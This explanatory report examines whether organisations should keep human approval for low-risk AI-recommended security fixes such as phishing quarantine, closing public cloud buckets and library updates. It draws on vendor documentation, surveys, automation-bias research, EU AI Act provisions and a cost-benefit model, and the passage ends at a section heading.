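# Human review of low-risk AI security recommendations before automated remediation

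## How a security finding becomes an automatic fix

Organisations receive a steady stream of warnings about their computer systems, such as a message that looks like fraud, a folder that strangers can read, or a program with a published flaw. Security staff call such a warning a finding, and the change that removes or contains the problem a remediation. In larger organisations, the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors systems and responds to alerts, handles both. Since about 2023, vendors have been building generative AI, mostly large language models, into the tools these teams use. The software assesses whether a finding is real, recommends a remediation and explains the recommendation in plain language. Many products can then apply the fix automatically.

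Most organisations don't yet let AI security tools apply fixes on their own. An employee approves or rejects each recommendation first, which is called human review or human in the loop, and the rule often covers even fixes that could do very little damage. Whether the employee adds anything depends on how much the software has already checked and on what a wrong decision would cause. Both vary a lot, even among routine jobs. For example, three everyday fixes can go wrong in quite different ways: quarantining a suspected phishing email (a message that poses as a trusted sender to steal passwords or plant malware), closing public access to a cloud storage bucket (a container for files on a provider's servers) and updating a software library (a package of other people's code on which a program relies).

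### One email, from detection to rollback

Suppose forty employees receive a message with a link to a fake login page. Their employer uses Microsoft Defender for Office 365, an email security product with a feature for automated investigation and response (AIR). A scanner recognises the link as malicious after the message has reached their inboxes. According to Microsoft's *Automated remediation in Automated investigation and response (AIR)*, the software then groups every message that contains the link into a cluster and checks where the copies are.

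A finding at this stage is still a suspicion, and the average security alert is weak evidence of an attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. A known malicious link is presumably much stronger evidence, but something still has to separate real attacks from false alarms.

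Generative AI enters the process at the assessment step. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent sorts messages reported by employees into threats and false alarms. A related agent handles a wider range of alerts and, according to Microsoft, records each verdict with its evidence and reasons in natural language.

If copies of the message are still in mailboxes, AIR recommends an action, typically to "soft delete" the cluster. A soft delete removes the messages from inboxes but keeps recoverable copies for a while. By default, the action doesn't run until a member of the security team approves it. Microsoft advises customers to approve or reject pending actions as soon as possible so that investigations finish on time.

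*Process*, a written procedure from the British charity Marie Curie, gives a fair idea of this review in practice. The employee filters for pending actions, opens the email and analyses it, then approves the deletion if the email is phishing or malware and rejects the deletion if it is a false positive. The employee also sets the search window to at least two weeks back, which suggests that some requests wait a good while. People can still click on a phishing email while it awaits approval.

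After approval, the system removes the messages from the forty inboxes (execution), and staff can search to confirm that they are gone (verification). The search doesn't show whether the messages should have been deleted, and staff may not find out until somebody complains. An analyst can then reverse the deletion (rollback) by selecting "Move to Inbox", provided the organisation still has copies under its retention policy.

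An administrator can remove only the review step from this sequence. Microsoft told customers when it introduced this setting that it is off by default. The setting initially covered clusters of messages that share a malicious file or link. It can only soft-delete messages, and clusters of more than 10,000 messages still need human approval. Under a Microsoft roadmap entry last updated in February 2026, automatic approval extends to clusters of messages that merely resemble one another, a looser test than a shared malicious link.

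### The bucket and the library

The sequence is similar for storage buckets, but the verification step is weaker than it looks. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, has a tool that raises a yellow finding when the public can list or read a bucket's contents, according to AWS's *ACCT.08*. One available fix is a runbook, a script of set steps. AWS says the runbook turns on four settings that block or ignore the permissions that let outsiders in, then reads the settings back to verify the change.

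So the runbook confirms that the bucket is closed, but not whether anyone needed it open. If the company's website loads its product photographs from that bucket, the script reports success even though the photographs no longer appear on the site. AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access* recommends blocking all public access, but tells customers to check first that their applications will work without it. That check takes knowledge of the business, which security tools often lack, as Simon (2024) points out in *Assistive vs Automatic Remediation*. Simon ran product marketing at a security vendor, so his article is not neutral, but on this point he is conceding a weakness in his own industry's products.

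When a software library has a vulnerability, an AI agent can do much of the checking before a human reviews the fix. Dependabot, a service from the code-hosting company GitHub, warns developers when a library they use has a known vulnerability. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026) announced that developers can assign these warnings to an AI coding agent. The agent reads the advisory, checks how the program uses the library, tries to repair any tests that the update breaks, and opens a draft pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only when someone merges it. GitHub says developers can read the agent's log if it finds no fix.

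GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes a related feature that goes further. For flaws in a company's own code, an agent reruns the original security scan on its own fix, and revises the fix if necessary, before asking a person to review it. The developer therefore starts with better evidence than the analyst with the email. But a clean scan shows only that the alert has gone away, and the tests cover only the behavior someone wrote them to check, so a library update can pass both and still break an untested feature.

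### A severe finding can have a harmless fix

Security tools usually rank findings by severity, which estimates the harm if nobody acts. Severity doesn't measure the risk of acting, which is the harm if the fix is wrong. People easily confuse the two, partly because the severity score appears at the top of the screen. Ndichu and colleagues list severity-based skimming and over-reliance on severity scores among the habits analysts fall into when alerts overwhelm them.

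The severity of a security finding does not determine the risk of fixing it automatically. A minor flaw on a server that processes card payments might need only a small patch, but if the patch requires a restart, applying it at noon on a Saturday would stop the shop from taking money. A critical finding might be an intruder using a stolen account from a single internet address, which can be blocked in seconds and unblocked by deleting one line. A firm that automated fixes for low-severity findings and kept human review for critical ones would restart the payment server unattended and leave the intruder alone until someone was available to review the finding.

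A low-risk action, then, is one that does little harm if it is wrong. Three properties decide this.

A fix's reversibility depends on whether staff can restore the earlier state, and how soon. All three everyday fixes are reversible in principle. But staff can restore a deleted email only while the retention policy keeps a copy, and restoring a soft-deleted email doesn't undo the harm if the recipient needed it earlier. Reverting a library is easy in the first hour but much harder once the new version has converted a database to its own format.

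Blast radius is the number of systems, users or records that one wrong action can affect. It can vary widely for the same setting. AWS, for example, lets customers block public access to storage for one bucket, a whole account or an entire organisation, where the policy spreads automatically to every member account. Microsoft's limit of 10,000 messages also caps blast radius, but the cap is fairly high, so a wrong deletion of 9,000 emails goes through without anyone's approval.

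How much people lose from a wrong fix depends more on the contents affected than on the type of fix. Hiding a newsletter does almost no harm, while hiding a court's notice of a deadline might do a great deal, even though the technical action is the same. So neither "email quarantine" nor "closing a bucket" can be classed as low-risk as a whole category. For example, closing a bucket of old press photographs in a test account is low-risk, but closing the bucket behind the company's website could take the site's content offline.

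### Ten levels between advice and action

Engineers debated how much to automate long before language models, mostly for aircraft and control rooms. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave the field its standard vocabulary, building on a ten-level scale that Sheridan had helped devise in the 1970s.

| Level | What the computer does | Applied to the phishing email |
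|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | An analyst finds and deletes the message |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The tool lists every possible response |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The tool lists "delete" and "block the sender" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The tool recommends deletion, and the analyst does it by hand |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The analyst clicks "Approve" and the tool deletes |
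| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The tool deletes in ten minutes unless someone objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The tool deletes and notifies the analyst |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The tool deletes and keeps a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The tool deletes and reports only the cases it selects |
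| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The tool deletes, with no notice and no veto |

Human in the loop is level 5. Human on the loop, in which the system acts without prior approval while a person watches and can stop or undo the action, covers levels 6 and 7. Level 8 is a doubtful case because a person is on the loop only if somebody reads the log. Microsoft's automatic deletion seems to be at about level 8. It lists what the software has removed on a history page that staff can filter, so a team that never opens the page has nobody on the loop, regardless of its policy.

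Parasuraman and colleagues also split the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. GitHub's agents do nearly all of the analysis on their own but stop at level 5 before changing the live program, so neither "automatic" nor "manual" describes them well. The same paper argues that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, an analyst who no longer approves deletions instead supervises a process in which she rarely has to intervene.

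In *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) reduce the scale to five levels for SOCs and propose that the level should vary with the task's complexity, its risk and the trust the system has earned. They object to designs that treat autonomy as an on-off switch. This seems right, and the email setting already works this way to a small extent, but they demonstrated the scheme in a simulated network, which is better evidence that it is coherent than that it works in a busy SOC. Commercial tools leave the choice to the buyer. AWS's configuration-checking service offers a manual and an automatic mode for every remediation action, regardless of risk.

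### Fixed rules and generated fixes

Automatic remediation is older than generative AI, and most of it runs on fixed rules. AWS's remediation service uses documents that define in advance what will happen to a misconfigured resource. SOC playbooks similarly follow prewritten conditions, such as isolating a laptop if a file matches known malware. Even a bad rule behaves consistently, so an engineer can read it, test it, and have a good idea of what it will do each time it runs.

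A language model composes its answer piece by piece, and the software usually picks each piece with some randomness from among the likely ones. Two runs on an identical alert can therefore produce different fixes. Given a vulnerable library, one run might move to the nearest patched version, while another jumps to a new major version and rewrites the code that calls it. GitHub lets developers assign several agents to the same alert, which is useful because their fixes can differ. Engineers can turn the randomness down, but a slightly different wording of the alert may still change the result. A fixed script that has worked a hundred times on the same input will almost certainly work again, but a hundred good fixes from a model are only evidence of how often it is right, not a guarantee that the next fix will be good.

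The model generates its explanation in the same way as its recommendation, so a fluent explanation is mostly evidence that the model writes well. Explanations of email findings can easily mislead, because Microsoft acknowledges that bulk mail and legitimate campaigns commonly share the features of an attack, such as the subject line, body text and sender's domain. For example, a recommendation might describe forty near-identical messages that arrived within ten minutes from one outside domain, all with the same login link. That description could be accurate even if the messages were the payroll provider's annual tax notice.

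Ndichu and colleagues recommend that evaluations of generative tools report a hallucination rate, which is how often the model's output is false or unsupported. This rate is useful, but it would miss the payroll case, where only the conclusion is wrong. They also recommend testing for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process. This is an obvious concern with phishing, since the attacker wrote the email being assessed.

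### Errors of commission and omission

Reviewers are supposed to catch such mistakes, but automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself, gets in the way. It produces two kinds of error: people follow wrong advice, or they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Experimenters have measured the size of this bias in several professions.

A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. For example, an analyst reads an AI's summary of forty near-identical messages, finds nothing to dispute, and approves their deletion, but the messages are a tax notice from the company's payroll firm. A search of the company's supplier list would have turned up the firm.

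An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. For example, an employee reports a strange message that links to a fake login page, and the triage agent marks it as a false alarm. Before the agent was introduced, the analyst would have opened the message, but now the analyst moves on to the next item and the page keeps collecting passwords.

An approval step can stop only commission errors, because reviewers see the actions the software recommends but not the messages it passed over. A firm that reviews every quarantine is therefore as exposed to missed phishing as one that reviews none, and perhaps more so if its analysts would otherwise have spent that time looking for what the tool had missed.

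## What organisations say they do, and why

Most organisations say in surveys that they still keep the approval step. The most detailed figures come from *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a report by Darktrace, a British company that sells AI security software. For the report, the research firm AimPoint Group surveyed 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries in October and November 2025. The results on autonomy are in the chapter *How AI is reshaping cybersecurity operations* (2026).

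Respondents picked the description that fitted AI in their own SOC. Seventy percent said it can act with human approval, 13% said it only recommends, and 14% said it can act independently, "including taking some remediation actions". Chief information security officers (CISOs), who run security for a whole organisation, reported more autonomy than respondents in other jobs.

| AI in the respondent's SOC | Everyone | CISOs | IT managers | Security architects | Threat analysts |
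|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts independently, including some remediation | 14% | 18% | 15% | 9% | 9% |
| Acts with human approval | 70% | 75% | 71% | 61% | 58% |
| Only recommends | 13% | 5% | 12% | 25% | 27% |
| Plays no role in decisions | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Not sure | 1% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 4% |

Darktrace suggests that executives overestimate how advanced their tools are. This may be right, but the company doesn't claim to have matched executives with analysts from the same organisations. Operators, analysts and incident responders together also made up only 8% of the sample, or about 120 people.

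Analysts and CISOs disagree more about whether AI only recommends fixes, which 27% of analysts reported but only 5% of CISOs did. This distinction separates level 4 on the ten-level scale, where the analyst carries out the fix, from level 5, where the tool does. A CISO who rarely opens the console could easily confuse the two.

### Where the 86% comes from

Darktrace also states the result more strongly in *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), an article from August, which claims that 86% do not allow AI to take "even small remediation actions" without human oversight. Darktrace did not ask about small actions separately, so the figure does not specifically measure review of low-risk actions. The 86% includes everyone who did not choose the 14% answer, including people who weren't sure and those whose AI plays no role in decisions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, summarised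 the same result as 14% and left out the word "small".

The extra word changes the meaning a lot. A company might let its software quarantine phishing emails unattended but require approval for everything else. Its CISO could answer "independently", because the tool takes some remediation actions, or "with human approval", because that describes most of the work. The second answer would put the company among the 86% that supposedly bar even small actions. Nobody knows how many companies are in this position.

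Darktrace also asked about AI in general, not just generative AI. For about twenty years, spam filters have used machine learning to divert email without anyone's approval. If respondents had counted those filters, the 14% would presumably be much higher, so they probably had something newer in mind, but the figures don't show what.

No published survey appears to have asked organisations whether they review low-risk recommendations from generative AI. The nearest ones ask about something else:

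- Cobalt, a company that tests clients' defences by attacking them, surveyed around 450 security professionals. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds*, 47% use automation for low-risk environments, up 22 percentage points in a year. But this is automation that looks for flaws, and it doesn't fix them.
- Action1, which sells patching software, asked system administrators whether they would let AI deploy patches across production systems without human supervision. Kiteworks' *Sysadmins Limit AI Autonomy in Production Systems* gives the answers: 53% would require oversight and 14% would allow it. The poll was large, with over 1,000 respondents according to SC Media's *Sysadmin AI adoption lags behind 2024 predictions*, but patching every live system at once is about as far from a low-risk action as routine maintenance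 gets.
- Strike48, another vendor, asked 100 CISOs about first-level SOC work, the routine sorting of alerts. In Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026), 84% agreed that AI agents should be doing it, but only 22% were ready to automate it fully. Routine work isn't always low-risk, though, since a wrongly dismissed alert can be a missed attack.

Cobalt's result at least suggests that many organisations already sort their systems by risk before deciding how much to automate.

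### Why Kai found 32%

Wakefield Research surveyed 500 CISOs in June 2026 for Kai, a security company that sells automated remediation. All worked at private-sector companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, 32% already allow automated remediation without human approval, a much higher figure than Darktrace's.

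Respondents' roles account for about 4 of the 18 percentage points between the two headline figures. Kai surveyed only CISOs, and Darktrace's CISOs also reported more autonomy (18%) than its other respondents. Kai's companies may also be larger. About 61% of Darktrace's respondents worked at organisations with fewer than 5,000 employees, and large companies can afford engineers to build and maintain automation. Practice may also have changed in the seven or eight months between the surveys.

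The wording probably matters more. Darktrace asked for one label for the whole SOC. Kai seems to have asked which activities an organisation automates, because it reports separate figures for finding equipment on the network (55%), ranking vulnerabilities (49%) and remediation (32%). A company that automatically updates only its web browsers could truthfully tell Kai that it automates remediation and tell Darktrace that AI in its SOC needs approval. Kai also used the term "automated", which covers the fixed scripts that companies ran long before language models.

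The 32% may not all act without approval. SecurityInfoWatch reports the same figure as companies that "permit automated remediation actions" and doesn't mention approval. More than 60% of the CISOs also said that validating fixes and automated actions still require human intervention. Neither article gives Kai's exact question, so it's unclear whether a CISO whose staff approve each automated patch would have answered yes.

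Sponsorship is a weaker explanation, because both companies sell software that acts on its own and want customers to allow it. Sponsorship probably does affect how they present their numbers. Darktrace says human approval causes delays and backlogs, and argues that removing it would free analysts' time. Kai released its findings alongside a new auto-remediation feature. But an independent survey could have produced either number by asking the same questions.

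So neither figure is a good estimate of how many organisations automate low-risk fixes. The true share could well be above 14%, since Darktrace's question probably missed some partial automation. Full autonomy seems rare. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 7% of practitioners whose organisations use AI for security call their deployment fully autonomous, meaning it runs with very little oversight.

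### How much people trust unreviewed decisions

Bromiley's survey, for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, drew 536 responses from IT and security professionals. It has a vendor sponsor too, and Bromiley works for a security company, but his results are hardly an advertisement for automation. Respondents ticked the kinds of decision in which they had confidence in AI without human involvement. Not one kind reached half:

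| Decision | Confident without human involvement |
|---|---|
| Classifying threats | 49% |
| Prioritising vulnerabilities | 40% |
| Triaging alerts | 37% |
| Responding to incidents | 37% |
| Confirming that a threat is real | 30% |
| Detecting unusual behavior | 29% |

Respondents are more confident in AI when it sorts things into known categories than when it has to judge something new, which is sensible. However, more of them trust AI to respond to an incident than to confirm that there is one, even though responding to a false alarm is a mistake however well the software does it. They may have been thinking of different incidents, or they may have answered quickly. Either way, the 37% is weak support for letting AI apply fixes unreviewed.

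About 65% of respondents said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. Another 32% said it never had. Bromiley doesn't report how many recommendations each team received, so these counts can't be converted into error rates. A tool that misled a team 20 times in 20,000 recommendations would look worse in this survey than one that did so 5 times in 50, although its error rate would be a hundredth as high.

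Few teams collect the data needed to decide whether to drop human approval. While 45% track the time and money saved, 37% track precision, the share of the AI's warnings that turn out to be right. Only 25% track recall, the share of real threats the AI catches, and 17% formally track its false-positive rate, usually the share of harmless events it flags. Precision is the most useful of these measures for the decision because it shows how often an automatic fix would hit something harmless. Recall matters too, but approving recommendations doesn't improve it.

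Most organisations that require approval probably don't know how often their tool's recommendations are wrong. This makes caution reasonable for now, but unless they measure the error rate, they will have no better basis next year for deciding whether to keep requiring approval.

### What practitioners worry about

When asked what stops them automating more, 52% of the CISOs Kai surveyed named a lack of trust in automated decisions. Similarly, in Seemplicity's *2026 Exposure Management Report* (2026), 88% of organisations use AI but only 31% trust its recommendations. But "lack of trust" means little more than that people would rather check, so interviews are better for finding out what they expect to go wrong.

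*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. All had used language models. Most wanted to keep a human in the loop, and most said that success depends on reliable output. One red teamer, whose job is to attack an organisation's own systems to find weaknesses, objected to relying on chance, saying "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms."

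About half of the practitioners blamed the errors more on missing context than on the model. A SOC manager described a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspected data theft. Large encrypted transfers at night look suspicious to anyone who doesn't know the backup schedule. A better model wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the missing information was about the company. Several practitioners admitted that their own SOCs can't supply the right data, partly because customers own many security products that don't work together.

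If software had acted on that mistake, it might have stopped the backups. Practitioners fear this kind of disruption, and the same manager gave the examples of blocking a legitimate partner's domain or isolating a critical server. A spokesman for the patching company Action1 similarly says in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI and Automation Fall Short of Sysadmin Expectations* that administrators want to keep authority over high-impact decisions. These actions could all cause widespread disruption, which is a good reason to review them but doesn't explain why anyone needs to approve the quarantine of a single newsletter.

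The interviews also show how a preference about detection can create a need for review. Most of Thurner and colleagues' participants wanted language models to lean towards false positives, because a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm. This makes sense when a person checks the output. But a model tuned this way will also recommend more wrong fixes, so its owner can't safely remove the person. An organisation could avoid this by setting a stricter threshold for acting than for raising an alert.

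Many participants wanted better explanations so that they could check the model's reasoning. Among Darktrace's respondents, 74% are limiting AI's autonomy until explainability improves, though 89% say they already have good visibility into the reasoning behind its outputs. These answers are consistent if people can see the reasoning but don't think it is good enough to act on. One engineer told Thurner and colleagues that a model can give a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer. If so, a longer explanation might make a reviewer more likely to approve a mistake.

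Only one analyst argued directly for automating a low-risk action, saying that acting late is riskier than misjudging an alert because an administrator can unlock an account the next day if the software locks it by mistake. That argument is fair for an ordinary office account but much less convincing for a hospital pharmacist on a night shift, so the organisation would still have to decide whose accounts the software may lock. Another analyst thought automated actions were too risky in general.

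Software developers who use AI coding agents seem to sort actions by risk without needing a policy. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about agents' permission requests. 98% were more willing to grant read-only access, and 81% were more willing when the request had clear limits. But 69% were less willing to let the agent delete files, and 56% would never grant it full administrative control of a machine. Interviewees also considered whether they could undo an action. One relied on backups to recover from mistakes but still preferred to do any deleting personally.

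Developers' answers suggest that people find it fairly natural to treat low-risk actions differently, although developers usually risk their own work, while a SOC analyst can lock out a colleague or take down a shop. In an organisation, somebody must also write the categories down, get others to agree to them and defend them after a mistake. Requiring a person to approve everything avoids that work, which may be part of its appeal.

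### Who takes the blame

A CISO in Thurner and colleagues' study asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the CISO or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake. The CISO said that customers whose files an attacker had encrypted would want accountability and wouldn't care about the technology. According to Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026), based on a survey of 500 security professionals that the company commissioned, executives now ask the same question, including whose job it was to catch a threat the model missed.

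Human approval makes it easy to identify who is responsible, because every action has a name beside it. But the person named may have had very little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a person working with an automated system can end up taking the blame for its failures, which protects the system at that person's expense. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

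One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early accounts blamed the plant's operators, but a light on their control panel had misled them about a valve. The light showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close, but the valve was stuck open.

An analyst with 300 recommendations to approve in a shift could be in a similar position. If one of them deletes the payroll firm's tax notice, the log will record that the analyst approved it, but not that the screen showed nothing about who the sender was, or that an eight-hour shift allowed about a minute and a half for each decision. The organisation can then hold the analyst responsible, whether or not the review was a real check.

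Elish based her argument on a few accidents and how people reported them, so it shows that people can take the blame for an automated system's errors but not how often they do. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens to SOC analysts. A named approver might also take more care, which would be a good reason to have one. But some of Thurner and colleagues' participants thought analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI system. If they are right, an analyst could be blamed for a decision they had not felt responsible for.

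Someone can be accountable for automated actions without approving each one. A manager who decides that software may quarantine certain emails without review can sign that decision and answer for the results. Responsibility then falls on the person who chose the rule, who usually has more control over the outcome than the analyst on duty.

### Does the law require it?

Governance and compliance concerns ranked second among the obstacles in Kai's survey, at 43%, so some organisations may think the law requires approval. Thurner and colleagues found that practitioners in the EU disagreed on this. One was sure there were no regulations, while another considered regulations "showstoppers", especially for automation.

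The most likely source of such a duty is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight. It applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, mainly those for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and those that form part of certain regulated products. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The article does not require a person to approve every action in advance, except in remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people must in most cases confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a human on the loop could be enough if that person can intervene in practice.

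These duties don't apply yet. Most of them were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Most security tools probably won't be high-risk even then. The closest category on the list is critical infrastructure, which covers AI used as a "safety component" in running systems such as electricity grids, water supplies and important digital networks. Under recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals guide interpretation and don't create exemptions by themselves, but this one is very clear.

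But the recital covers only the infrastructure category. A tool that monitors employees to detect insider threats might still be high-risk under the employment category if the company also uses it to evaluate their behavior. Quarantining a phishing email, closing a storage bucket or updating a library doesn't involve evaluating employees.

So the AI Act doesn't explain why organisations review low-risk fixes. Other rules might, such as contracts with customers, industry regulations or a company's own change-approval standards. "Governance and compliance" in Kai's survey could mean any of these. Mistaken beliefs about the law can also keep human review in place, since an engineer who thinks the law forbids automation is unlikely to propose it.

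### What people don't tell surveys

Darktrace's 70% is the share who say that AI needs approval, which doesn't show how many approvers read what they approve. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% of developers said they read permission requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think the last figure is probably too low because it is self-reported. A SOC manager in Thurner and colleagues' study predicted the same drift in security work, with analysts skipping one review because the tool has been fine so far, then skipping the next. Thurner and colleagues also warn that their participants may have exaggerated how thoroughly they check.

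Respondents can't report errors they never noticed. Of the 32% of Bromiley's respondents who said AI had never misled their team, some probably had accurate tools, and others may have followed bad advice without finding out. A team that reviews carefully will find more mistakes and so make its tool look worse in a survey. None of these surveys measured how many wrong recommendations reviewers stop, which is the main thing an organisation would need to know before dropping the review.

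Managers may not know what their staff do. Bromiley asked a separate group of 57 senior leaders the same question about AI governance, and 50% reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. Most of Darktrace's respondents held leadership roles, so its headline figures mainly reflect what managers believe happens in the SOC.

People are also unlikely to give inertia as a reason for requiring human approval. Microsoft leaves automatic deletion of phishing emails off by default, so an organisation that has never looked at the setting requires approval without anyone having decided that it should. Its CISO could truthfully tell Darktrace that AI acts only with approval. If asked why, the CISO would probably mention trust or accountability rather than admit that nobody had checked the setting.

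## When checking a recommendation is worth its cost

An organisation that looks at the setting has to decide whether to keep approval. Approval stops some wrong fixes, but it also takes up an analyst's time, delays correct fixes and sometimes blocks them. Whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks depends on seven quantities. The table defines them and gives illustrative values, not measurements, for one job, closing public access to a storage bucket.

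| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of recommendations that are wrong | 2% |
| d | Share of wrong recommendations the reviewer catches | 60% |
| C | Cost of applying a wrong recommendation | $5,000 |
| r | Cost of the reviewer's time per recommendation | $4 |
| w | Cost of delaying a right fix | $1 |
| f | Share of right fixes the reviewer wrongly rejects | 3% |
| m | Cost of each wrong rejection | $50 |

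Without review, the organisation pays C whenever the tool is wrong, so the average cost per recommendation is p·C. With review, only the mistakes that the reviewer misses do harm, which reduces this cost to p·(1 − d)·C. The saving is therefore p·d·C. Against that, every recommendation costs r in reviewer time. The share of fixes that were right, 1 − p, also costs w in delay, and the reviewer wrongly rejects a fraction f of them at a cost of m each. Review pays when

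**p·d·C > r + (1 − p)(w + f·m)**

This is ordinary decision theory. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses the same kind of calculation to choose whether a person or a machine should detect faults. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives almost the same rule for checking what software has read from financial documents. It combines every cost of review into a single figure, with a warning that real cases may need to allow for queues and errors that reviewers introduce. The rule in this report covers those two costs with w and f·m.

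### Closing a bucket, in dollars

Suppose the tool recommends closing 1,000 buckets, and a wrong closure takes the photographs off a company's website. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, the 20 mistakes would cost $100,000 without review. The reviewer catches 12 of them, which saves $60,000.

The reviewer's time costs $4,000, and delays to the 980 correct closures cost another $980. The reviewer also rejects about 29 closures that should have gone ahead, which leaves those buckets open to strangers and costs $1,470. These costs total $6,450, leaving the company a net saving of $53,550 from review.

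Review therefore costs $6.45 per recommendation and stops a wrong closure 1.2% of the time, so it breaks even when C, the cost of a wrong closure, is about $538. C is probably well below that for a bucket of old press photographs in a test account. If it is $100, for the hour somebody spends finding the problem and reopening the bucket, review loses about $5 per recommendation.

Review is also less valuable when the tool is more accurate, but if mistakes are expensive, it remains worth its cost even at low error rates. With C at $5,000, review saves money until p falls to about 0.22%, or one wrong closure in 460.

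If the reviewer catches only 30% of mistakes, both thresholds double. The break-even cost rises to $1,075, and review no longer saves money once the tool's error rate falls below about 0.43%. Reviewing the website's bucket still saves money at a 2% error rate, although the net saving falls to $23,550. But for a bucket where a wrong closure costs $800, the less effective reviewer costs more than the mistakes they prevent.

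Delay costs more for phishing, where w might be $20 instead of $1 because people can click before the email is deleted. With the other values unchanged, review would be worthwhile only if a wrong deletion cost more than about $2,090. Some deleted emails are worth that much, but most surely aren't.

### Reviewers check less as tools improve

Experiments on people who check automated advice can provide values for d, but those values may be wrong after a software upgrade. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks an AI's draft for as long as further checking is worth the time. In its example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, but 600 minutes to deal with if it goes undetected. With those figures, checking is no longer worth the time once the AI's error rate falls below about 0.85%.

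Above that rate, a worker who knows how often the AI is wrong lets an error through in about 0.85% of drafts however good the AI is, because the worker checks less when the AI is better. By Lijo's formulas, if 2% of drafts are wrong, the worker spends just over four minutes on each draft and catches about 58% of the errors. If the AI improves to 1%, the worker spends less than a minute on each draft and catches about 15%. If the AI improved that much in a year, a company that reused last year's d would greatly overestimate the share of errors its reviewers catch.

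Reviewers may also misjudge a tool's accuracy, and when a fairly accurate tool does routine work, trusting it too little can waste more time than trusting it too much. Lijo advises leaning towards suspicion, because believing an AI to be ten times more accurate than it is can waste 33.5 minutes per task, while believing it ten times less accurate wastes only 7. But the larger figure applies only to an AI that is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time. At a 2% error rate, the same formulas show that too much trust wastes about 2.5 minutes per task, while too much suspicion still wastes 7.

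Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked figures in draft briefs against company filings. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The test used one AI model and stated costs, and people may behave differently.

### The monitor who loses the skill

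Practice also affects d. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a process can make the remaining human job harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants and aircraft, where a computer handled normal operation while a person watched for faults and took over if necessary. Skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only been watching may have become a beginner. That person has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

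Operators also lose their sense of what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for the process. Someone answering an alarm has no time to do this. In a SOC, an analyst who has closed buckets by hand probably knows which teams publish from them and whom to phone, but a new analyst who has only clicked "Approve" may never learn this.

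Bainbridge also objects that companies install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check it. If the computer uses more information than a person can, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of checking an "impossible task". Checking security fixes is often difficult but possible, because the analyst may know something the tool doesn't, such as that marketing still uses the storage bucket.

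This argument does not clearly favor keeping approval. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could stay attentive for only about half an hour when watching a display where little happened. That is closer to the job of a human on the loop, who monitors automated actions, than to that of an analyst clearing a queue of approvals, so dropping approval could make the analyst's job harder. But requiring some action doesn't guarantee attention either. Bainbridge noted that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

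Bainbridge suggested regular hands-on work or simulator practice, and thought the most successful automation might need the most operator training. Organizations that automate fixes would therefore need to train their operators, whether or not anyone approves each fix. The paper is short and relies on other people's studies, so it doesn't estimate how quickly d falls.

### Mistakes that arrive together

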